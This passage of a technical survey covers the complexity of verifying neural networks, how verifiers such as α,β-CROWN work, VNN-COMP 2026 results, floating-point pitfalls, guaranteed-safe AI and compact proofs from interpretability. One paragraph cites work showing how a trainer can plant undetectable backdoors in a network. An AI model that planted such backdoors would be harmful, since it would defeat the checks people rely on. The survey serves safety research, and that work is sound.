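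Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in the number of input variables. The problem therefore probably isn't fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the network's size with an exponent that doesn't depend on the number of input variables. Such an algorithm would give a similar one for the clique problem, which is to find k nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. The standard assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1], is that the clique problem has no such algorithm. For deeper networks, the problem belongs to still harder classes, and if the depth is unlimited, it is NP-hard even with a single input variable. However, deciding whether two different inputs ever give the same output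 is fixed-parameter tractable for networks with one hidden layer.

### Transformers

For a transformer, the analogous question is whether it accepts any text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025), Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange prove that this is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually consider. It becomes decidable with a fixed number format, which they attribute to the limited attention of such transformers. Even then, some versions of the problem are NEXP-hard.

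Deciding whether a transformer accepts any text is in NP if the instance gives a maximum text length in unary, because an accepted text is itself a certificate. Without that limit, a small transformer may accept only texts vastly longer than its own description.

Pascal Bergsträßer, Ryan Cotterell and Anthony Lin prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that transformers with hard attention can describe some languages doubly exponentially more briefly than finite automata can. An automaton may need about 2^(2ⁿ) states to recognize the same language as a transformer whose size is roughly proportional to n. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ states.

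Suppose a text records a long computation and labels each memory cell with an address of n binary digits, which allows 2ⁿ cells. An attention head can find the latest earlier entry with the same address, so a small transformer can check that every cell changed correctly from one step to the next. A computation with 2ⁿ cells can run for about 2^(2ⁿ) steps, and the shortest text the transformer accepts can be just as long. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with exponential memory, so the problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

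The result also limits the extraction of automata from transformers. Yang and colleagues proved that one class of hard-attention transformers recognises exactly the star-free languages, so each of these transformers has an equivalent finite automaton, but that automaton can be too large to write down.

### Finding circuits

Researchers often try to understand a network by looking for a circuit, a small part that still produces some behaviour when they remove the rest. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed this search for feedforward networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Finding the smallest circuit that preserves the output is NP-hard even for a single input. If the circuit has to work on every input, even checking a proposed circuit requires proving that it preserves the output on all of them. Many of these problems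 remain hard when the network or the circuit is small in some respect, or when an approximate answer is enough.

Removing neurons one at a time can miss the smallest circuit because neurons can cancel each other out. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both doesn't. A search that restores any neuron whose removal changes the output will therefore keep both. To be sure of finding such cases, it would have to try removing combinations of neurons.

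Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a weaker goal and an easy one to reach. Adolfi and colleagues use the term for a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. The search puts the neurons in any order and tests whether the network works with only the first k. It works when k is the total number of neurons and, we may assume, fails when k is 0, so there is a k at which the first k neurons are enough but the first k − 1 are not. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a k in about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of useless neurons.

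Huang and colleagues pruned their D-RASP programs by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find the shortest program. A short program may therefore exist even for transformers where they found none.

### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, verifying ReLU networks takes more than polynomial time, but it might still take much less than exponential time. To prove stronger limits, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Under the strong version, SETH, the time required approaches 2ⁿ as the clauses get longer.

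AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both hypotheses in October 2026. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm works for every fixed clause length. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. It shrinks very slowly, though. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm that refutes ETH, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input.

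Neither result makes verifiers faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every assignment if the formula has fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula. The theoretical gain doesn't necessarily apply to networks either. Fortnow notes that translating other problems into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the new algorithm brings no advantage.

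The refutation does matter for lower bounds that assumed ETH or SETH:

| Result about networks | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Emptiness is undecidable for recurrent networks with exact arithmetic | None | None |
| The width-4 problem with a binary time bound has no polynomial-time algorithm | None | None |
| Exact ReLU verification has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | None |
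| ReLU verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | None |
| Checking every linear piece is essentially the best method | ETH | Loses its support |
| Attention over n tokens takes nearly n² steps | SETH | Loses its support |

As Fortnow points out, a bound that loses its support may still be true. Froese and colleagues used ETH to show that for networks of fixed depth, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to the number of inputs d, as it does when one checks every piece. Their proof translates the clique problem into a network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a new hypothesis by Szeider about cliques in a k × k grid of nodes. This hypothesis implies that the exponent for the ordinary clique problem must grow in proportion to k, so it would also restore the bound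 for networks.

The bound on attention concerns how long a transformer takes to run. An attention head normally compares every pair of tokens, which takes about n² comparisons for n tokens. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) proves that, under SETH, no method can compute attention in n^1.99 steps, or in n to any other fixed power below 2, even if the vectors' dimension grows far more slowly than log n. Its proof relies on the orthogonal vectors problem, as do those in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) and *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026). Given n lists of 0s and 1s, the problem asks whether any two never have a 1 in the same place. SETH implied that solving it takes nearly n² steps. The refutation of SETH doesn't show that it takes fewer, so researchers can still assume the nearly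 n² bound directly.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) considers another possible replacement for ETH, an older hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that no algorithm decides every formula of length L in 2^(L^0.99) steps, and the same holds for any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are not that fast, so they don't contradict it. The paper shows that many bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent. Since Soltanalian's construction needs only four neurons per clause, the hypothesis also implies that exact ReLU verification cannot always finish in 2^(L^0.99) steps, where L is the length of the network's description.

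Some researchers would prefer bounds that don't depend on a hypothesis. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations make such bounds more important but that proving them for general computers is far beyond current techniques.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems all concern the worst case, and their proofs use weights chosen to encode a formula or a machine. The width-4 network, for example, multiplies a number by 4 whenever the tape moves. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks whose updates never increase distances avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases. They also say their analysis doesn't explain how verifiers behave on trained networks. Experience with 3-SAT supports this caution, because solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with very many variables even though the problem is NP-complete.

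Some networks probably remain hard to verify exactly even after random noise destroys any exact coincidences among their weights, as the randomness of training would. In Soltanalian's analysis, an adversary chooses a network, and random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) then changes every weight and bias. If an exact verifier had a polynomial expected running time for every choice of network, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

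The proof uses formulas for which either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or no assignment satisfies more than 90% of them. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. The network's largest output is m/3 if all the clauses can be satisfied and at most 0.3m otherwise, so the gap grows in proportion to m. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but the probability that it changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.0003 for 64 clauses. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on the network's exact details. But the adversary still chose the underlying network, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained ones.

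A more direct argument applies to networks that are good at general tasks. Suppose a language model could reliably check whether an assignment satisfies a formula. Deciding whether any assignment, added to a prompt containing the formula, makes the model answer "satisfied" would again be 3-SAT, but for one fixed, trained network. Real models make mistakes and read a limited number of tokens, but the more reliably a model follows procedures described in its input, the more predicting its outputs amounts to predicting the results of those procedures.

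An attacker may also choose weights that are hard to check. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed how, if secure digital signatures exist, someone who trains a network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the network's outputs can detect.

The difficulty also depends on the question. For example, if a network's last operation is the clamp σ, a one-line proof shows that its output stays between 0 and 1 whatever the earlier layers compute.

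For ReLU networks, one useful measure of difficulty is the number of unstable neurons, those that are on for some inputs in the given region and off for others. If we know which k neurons are unstable, we have at most 2ᵏ on/off combinations to check, and each is a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly. The untidy network from the first section has two unstable neurons on its square, so there are at most four combinations. With 20, there are up to about a million. None of the theorems determines how many unstable neurons a trained network has.

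## How verifiers prove properties of trained networks

A verifier receives a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but in practice good bounds often rule out most of the on/off combinations of the ReLUs.

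For example, if both inputs to the hand-set maximum network lie between 0 and 1, its output can't exceed 1. A verifier has to prove this from the weights alone.

### Constraints and case splits

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and others published Reluplex, which treats verification as a search for a counterexample. On the square between 0 and 1, the second and third hidden neurons together contribute x₂. A counterexample would therefore have to satisfy

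0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
z = x₁ − x₂
h₁ = ReLU(z)
h₁ + x₂ > 1

Every constraint is linear except the ReLU, which is linear on each side of zero:

- If z ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂, and the last constraint becomes x₁ > 1. This contradicts the first line.
- If z ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, and the last constraint becomes x₂ > 1. This also contradicts the first line.

Neither case has a solution, so the property holds. Each further split can double the number of cases, so Reluplex delays splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by letting ReLU constraints fail temporarily and repairing them one at a time. It splits on a neuron only when repeated repairs don't help.

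Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

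### Bounds and branching

Most of this progress comes from bounding the output before splitting anything. The simplest method is interval propagation, which computes a range for each value from the ranges of the values before it:

| Value | Range |
|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 |
| h₁ | 0 to 1 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 |
| h₃ | 0 |
| output | 0 to 2 |

The true range of the output is 0 to 1. Interval bounds overestimate it because they don't account for h₁ and h₂ both depending on x₂. The value of h₁ can reach 1 only if x₂ is 0, and that of h₂ only if x₂ is 1.

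Linear bound propagation keeps track of such dependencies. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives an output of at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which never exceeds 1.5 on the square. This bound is tighter than 2 but still doesn't prove the property.

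The lower bound, α(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, depends on α. With α = 1 it equals x₁, which proves that the output is at least x₁, and with α = 0 it equals x₂, which proves that the output is at least x₂. Setting α = 1/2 proves neither inequality. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, adjusts slopes such as α by gradient ascent.

If the bounds are too loose, branch and bound divides the problem and computes new bounds for each part. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ makes h₁ linear in both parts. The output is then x₁ in one part and x₂ in the other, so it is at most 1 in both, which completes the proof. With intervals alone, this split would not improve the overall bound, because h₁ and h₂ can each still reach 1 in the part where x₁ ≥ x₂.

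To prove a bound on one part, a verifier may also need to use the condition that defines that part. Suppose it has to prove that the output is at least x₁ where h₁ is off. The output there is x₂, so the verifier must show that x₂ − x₁ is at least 0, but on the whole square this difference can be as low as −1. Where h₁ is off, x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the difference, for any β ≥ 0, cannot raise it. With β = 1 the sum is 0, so the difference is at least 0, which proves the claim. The β in the winner's name refers to multipliers of this kind.

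A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the square into smaller squares of side s, intervals bound the output by 1 + s. With a grid of 100 squares of side 0.1, it can therefore prove a limit of 1.1, but it can't prove a limit of exactly 1 with any grid. Cutting each input into ten parts in the same way would produce 100,000 boxes for five inputs and 10³⁰⁷² for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. For this reason, PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

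Other verifiers, such as CORA and NNV, represent a set of inputs as a geometric shape, track that shape through the network layer by layer, and check whether the final shape contains any forbidden outputs. Many verifiers first search for a counterexample with random samples or gradient ascent, since a single counterexample disproves the property.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of unstable neurons depends on the region as well as the network. If x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.7 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.3, the maximum network has no unstable neurons, and the bounds are enough to show that the output is x₁. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, all three hidden neurons are unstable. Interval bounds then place the output between −1 and 3, and only four of the eight on/off combinations can occur.

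Two of these neurons exist only because the network represents x₂ as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool ReluSplitter similarly makes verification problems harder by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the competition's 220 ReluSplitter problems. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and one other verifier each settled all of them, but there were only 120 that year.

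Training can make verification easier. In certified training, the training objective includes bounds on the worst output in a region, which favours weights for which simple bounds are tight. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers in this way and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each test image. One architecture appears twice in the results, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 or 8/255 in every pixel value, where 1/255 is one brightness step:

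| | Trained for 2/255 | Trained for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unchanged images | 85.4% | 57.7% |
| Correct and proved robust | 60.3% | 34.6% |
| Verifier ran out of time | 14.3% | 1.3% |

Robustness was much easier to prove or disprove for the second network, even though that network had to withstand changes four times as large. But it was also far less accurate, so getting tight bounds can mean giving up a lot of accuracy.

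### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 verifiers and 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The instances came from 30 benchmarks with a total of 553 networks. A verifier earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The winner settled 3,409 instances, or 94%, but nearly a third of these came from one benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters each. The table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN settled on some of the benchmarks. The 2025 results are from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

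| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (SafeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 175 | 177 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 129 | 160 |
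| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 43 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 123 |

Some instances changed between the years, so small differences mean little. The clearest gain is on CIFAR-100. On the traffic signs, all 36 answers in 2026 were counterexamples, so no verifier proved any property. The traffic-sign networks round weights or activations to 1 or −1, and such jumps are hard to bound with straight lines.

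VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved all of the VGG16 properties and left 77 of the transformers' properties unresolved. The choice of problems partly explains this. Some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel change. Most neurons then receive almost the same input, so few are unstable, and the verifier often finished in about nine seconds. In the transformer benchmark, every pixel value can change by 1/255. Its designers also removed the images on which an attack could fool the network and those that a simple bound could settle.

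Attention is also harder to bound. A ReLU is exactly linear after a split, but an attention score multiplies activations with each other, and softmax then applies exponentials and a division. No finite number of splits makes these operations linear. For example, if x and y lie between 0 and 1, the best linear bounds allow xy to be anything from 0 to 0.5 at the centre of the square, where its true value is 0.25. Halving both ranges cuts the width of this gap from 0.5 to 0.125, and further splits shrink it but never eliminate it.

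The designers had already simplified the transformers considerably. These models have two or three layers, classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation only shifts and rescales values by fixed amounts, so it is linear, unlike layer normalisation. Success on VGG16 is therefore little evidence that verifiers can handle language models, which have many more attention layers than these transformers and use normalisation that is difficult to verify.

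A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties in the competition's transformer benchmark. No other tool refuted any of them, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most images with counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so its result needs independent confirmation.

Konstantin Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits the problem into subproblems. On the 24 benchmarks in the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple produced only 544 proofs but found 1,007 counterexamples, so splitting and tighter bounds matter mostly for proofs.

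Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it combines many of the techniques described above. It settled 3,340 instances, 69 fewer than the winner, with no wrong answers. AI can evidently now build a competitive verifier quickly, but Vibecheck left even more of the transformer properties unsettled than α,β-CROWN did.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

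Verifiers are ordinary software and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample in the main track. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes mostly to a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where standard attacks would miss them.

The competition's scoring can miss false proofs because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet it earned full marks on two benchmarks.

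One remedy is to include problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino turned 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into ReLU networks. Four verifiers settled all 100, but the formulas had at most 100 variables, and ordinary SAT solvers can easily handle formulas that small. Ladner and colleagues also hope to eventually require verifiers to produce a proof that a separate program can check. For the maximum network, this proof could consist of the split on x₁ − x₂ and one linear bound for each part. A program that checks such proofs can be much simpler than the verifier that finds them.

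### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The hand-set network from the first section provably returns the larger of any two real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it fails on the inputs 3 and −100,000,000. The first hidden neuron should be 100,000,003, but near that value the format can represent only multiples of 8, so the result rounds to 100,000,000. The third neuron is also 100,000,000, and the two cancel, so the output is 0 instead of 3.

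Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 3 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 3. Different chips and software libraries may use different orders, so the same network can give slightly different answers on different machines.

In the 2025 competition, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth of violating the property. On CIFAR-100, the verifier NNV came first in the strict ranking, with claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 instances. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV fell to last place. The strict ranking also credited α,β-CROWN with counterexamples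 for 29 of the same 200 instances, so at least 19 instances counted as both proved and refuted.

The 2026 rules are stricter about inputs. A counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted set, since widening the set would change the problem. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof also keep theirs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a valid counterexample still depends on the implementation.

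A verifier can allow for its own rounding by always rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. The bounds also have to cover the rounding when the network itself runs. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on 912 pieces of such code, from single activation functions to complete networks. A proof about this code covers rounding as the programming language defines it, but the verifier has to reason about every rounded operation.

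### Stating the property

Even a perfect verifier proves only the property that someone writes down. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls what verifiers prove "properties" rather than "specifications". Robustness, for example, is only a partial requirement, since a network that classifies every image as a dog is perfectly robust.

Some requirements have a clear meaning but could not be written in VNN-LIB, the competition's format. Its first version could not describe a property that involves two networks, or one network run on two inputs. For a benchmark on power grids, the designers had to build the physical equations into the network because the format had no sines or cosines. Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, removes several of these limits. Requirements for controllers may also involve time. Bollig's example is a requirement that whenever a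 variable reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls below that threshold again.

A better format doesn't help when nobody knows how to define the requirement. The SafeNLP benchmark shows how much of a requirement can be lost when it is formalised. Part of the benchmark is based on a legal duty for chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. The designers took questions such as "Am I talking to a robot?", generated rewordings, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a vector. For each question, they then found the smallest box in 30-dimensional space that contains the vectors of its rewordings. The property to verify is that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as such a question.

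Across this task and a similar one on medical questions, verifiers proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. A counterexample is a vector, and there may be no sentence that the language model maps to it. A user may also phrase the question so that its vector falls outside every box. The proofs cover neither the language model that produces the vectors nor the chatbot that has to answer truthfully.

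"The model is honest" is harder still to formalize. One could define honesty as never asserting what the model represents as false. A formal version would need to specify which texts count as assertions, what they mean in context, and which activations represent the model's beliefs. Identifying beliefs requires decoding the activations, and an unrestricted decoding can find almost anything in a network. A verifier could prove a substitute property, for instance that the activation along some direction never exceeds a threshold when the model produces certain words. But the proof would only be as useful as the evidence that this direction represents belief.

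### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger part in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general proposal, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that it does so with at least a stated probability.

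Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as those already required of critical infrastructure, because AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide the evidence that their systems meet these standards. Dalrymple and colleagues think that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with systems that have none.

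Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that AI can do most of the work of finding proofs. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a short and well-understood program can check it, so people could rely on a proof from an AI system they don't trust. An AI system could also write an ordinary program that does the same job as a neural network and prove that program correct instead. MIPS, which turned recurrent networks into Python programs, was an early step in this direction.

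Language models have quickly improved at writing programs with proofs of correctness. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark (2025), gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it meets them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. On an older Dafny task, the best result rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

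In these tests, people supplied the specification. *VeriBench*, a 2026 benchmark, also requires the AI system to state the theorems its code should satisfy, which moves the difficulty from finding proofs towards choosing what to prove. Lean can check whether the proofs are valid, but a language model has to judge whether the theorems cover the intended ones.

Andrew Dickson raised a more basic objection in a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong. A proof is about a mathematical model, and for many of the most serious dangers no sufficiently accurate model exists. Proving that a new molecule can't harm people, for example, would require a precise model of the human body. It would also require accurate data about the current state of the world, and someone would have to keep checking that the physical system still matches the one in the proof.

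One reply is to make the world model deliberately cautious, so that it allows for everything that might happen, just as linear bounds allow for more outputs than a network can produce. This works well if the system acts through a narrow channel, such as a valve with a limited flow, but a model that allowed for every possible human reaction to a text would rule out almost everything a chatbot could write. Another reply is to use proofs where the world model is simple, for instance to make the software around an AI system resistant to intrusion. That could reduce the damage the system can do, but it wouldn't show that the system's advice is safe.

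Small versions of all three parts already exist for controllers. In one benchmark of the 2026 competition, a network called a certificate gives every state of a physical system a number that marks it as safe or unsafe. The verifier has to prove two properties:

1. Every state that the certificate marks as safe meets the safety requirement.
2. From every such state, the controller leads to another state that the certificate marks as safe.

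Together, these conditions imply that a system that starts in a marked state stays safe at every later step. The verifier only has to check one step, but it has to do so for every state in the permitted range. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The systems have two to six state variables, and the combined networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

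A related benchmark concerns the stability of a drone that moves in two dimensions. Two verifiers proved 68 of its 80 properties and refuted the other 12. To make the problem easier to verify, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. The proofs therefore apply only to a drone that moves as this network predicts, and extending them to the original equations would require a separate bound on the network's error.

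## Proofs that use an explanation of the mechanism

Knowing how a network does its task can shorten a proof about it, as it did for the maximum network with hand-set weights. The verifiers in the previous section do not use such knowledge, because they work from the weights alone.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this observation into a test of explanations. A correct explanation of a network's mechanism should help to prove how well the network performs in far fewer steps than running it on every input would take. They call such a proof compact, and they judge the explanation by the proof's length and by how close the proven bound is to the true performance.

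The bound comes from a verifier program V, which takes the weights and an explanation and returns a number that must satisfy

V(weights, explanation) ≤ true accuracy

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires this for every explanation, including false ones. V can use the explanation as a hint, but it has to check everything it relies on. An explanation that consists only of the claim that accuracy is 100% is therefore useless.

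Someone has to prove once, for all weights, that V never returns a number higher than the network's accuracy. The proof for a particular network consists of that argument and a record of V's run on the network's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so the number of operations in the run approximates the length of the proof. At one extreme, V can always return 0, which is correct but vacuous. At the other, V can run the network on every input without using the explanation, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations.

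### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starts to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU network. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to test them all. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92% of them.

The head gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1, so 31 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 30. On the input 10, 20, 30, 31, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 31 and nearly all the rest to 30. The output matrices then raise each number's output score in proportion to its attention, so 31 scores highest. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one input in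 7,000. The order of the numbers hardly affects the output, and neither does the path that bypasses the head.

The proofs that need less computation use parts of this account. The first relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. Take the input 12, 40, 7, 25. The last number, 25, is treated separately because the model gives its answer at that position. If the model is right on all sequences built from 40, 25 and 12, and on all those built from 40, 25 and 7, it must also be right on the original. V therefore only has to check triples of numbers, assuming the least favourable order for each. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, whatever the length of the input.

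The next proof avoids even the triples by treating all numbers well below the maximum as a group. It assumes that the head copies each of them as badly as it copies the worst one. If an input contains a number too close to the maximum, V counts the input as an error.

Adding the separate minima of two terms can give a bound far below the minimum of their sum. Suppose one term is 5 in case A and −5 in case B, and another is −5 in case A and 5 in case B. Their sum is always 0, but their minima add up to −10 because they occur in different cases. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average of one term into the other before taking the minima. This step alone doubled the bound for the second proof.

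Another group of proofs replaces the 64 × 64 table of attention scores with a single "size" value for each number, plus a bound on the error. This works because one pattern in the table, in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
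| Triples of numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Size values for attention | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Size values with a cheaper error bound | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

These are averages over the 151 models, for six of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried. The last two proofs save operations only when the vocabulary is larger. No strategy avoided multiplying out the matrices that do the copying, because the researchers had no compact account of how these matrices work together. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, and the researchers left rounding errors to future work.

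When the model must find the largest of 20 numbers, running every possible input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The proof by triples took less than two minutes and established an accuracy of 88.4% on average. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models for such variants with longer inputs.

Across all the strategies, proofs that use more of the explanation are much shorter but give looser bounds, because each simplification discards some detail of the weights. A looser bound is therefore not necessarily evidence against the explanation. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the simplification better. For one type, the strength of the main attention pattern relative to the next one explained 41% of the variation in the bound.

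### Structureless noise

The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call it structureless noise, meaning many small errors with no known pattern. A proof must allow for these errors combining in the most harmful way, unless that can be ruled out.

Suppose a layer multiplies 100 inputs, each 1 or −1, by a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are 0.1 or −0.1 with random signs. For a typical input, most of the terms cancel, and each output has a size of about 1. In the worst case, all 100 terms in an output have the same sign, and its size is 10. If a second matrix of the same kind follows, a bound based only on the limit of 10 must allow for outputs as large as 100 × 0.1 × 10 = 100.

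| Layers | Typical output | Worst case with matrices multiplied out | Worst case layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | about 8 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | about 8 | 1,000 |

Multiplying the matrices together first reveals most of the cancellation, but it takes a million multiplications for each pair, while the layer-by-layer bound needs about 10,000 operations per layer. A short proof saves time by skipping the calculation that would show the errors are harmless. With ReLUs between the layers, we can't even multiply the matrices once and use the result for all inputs.

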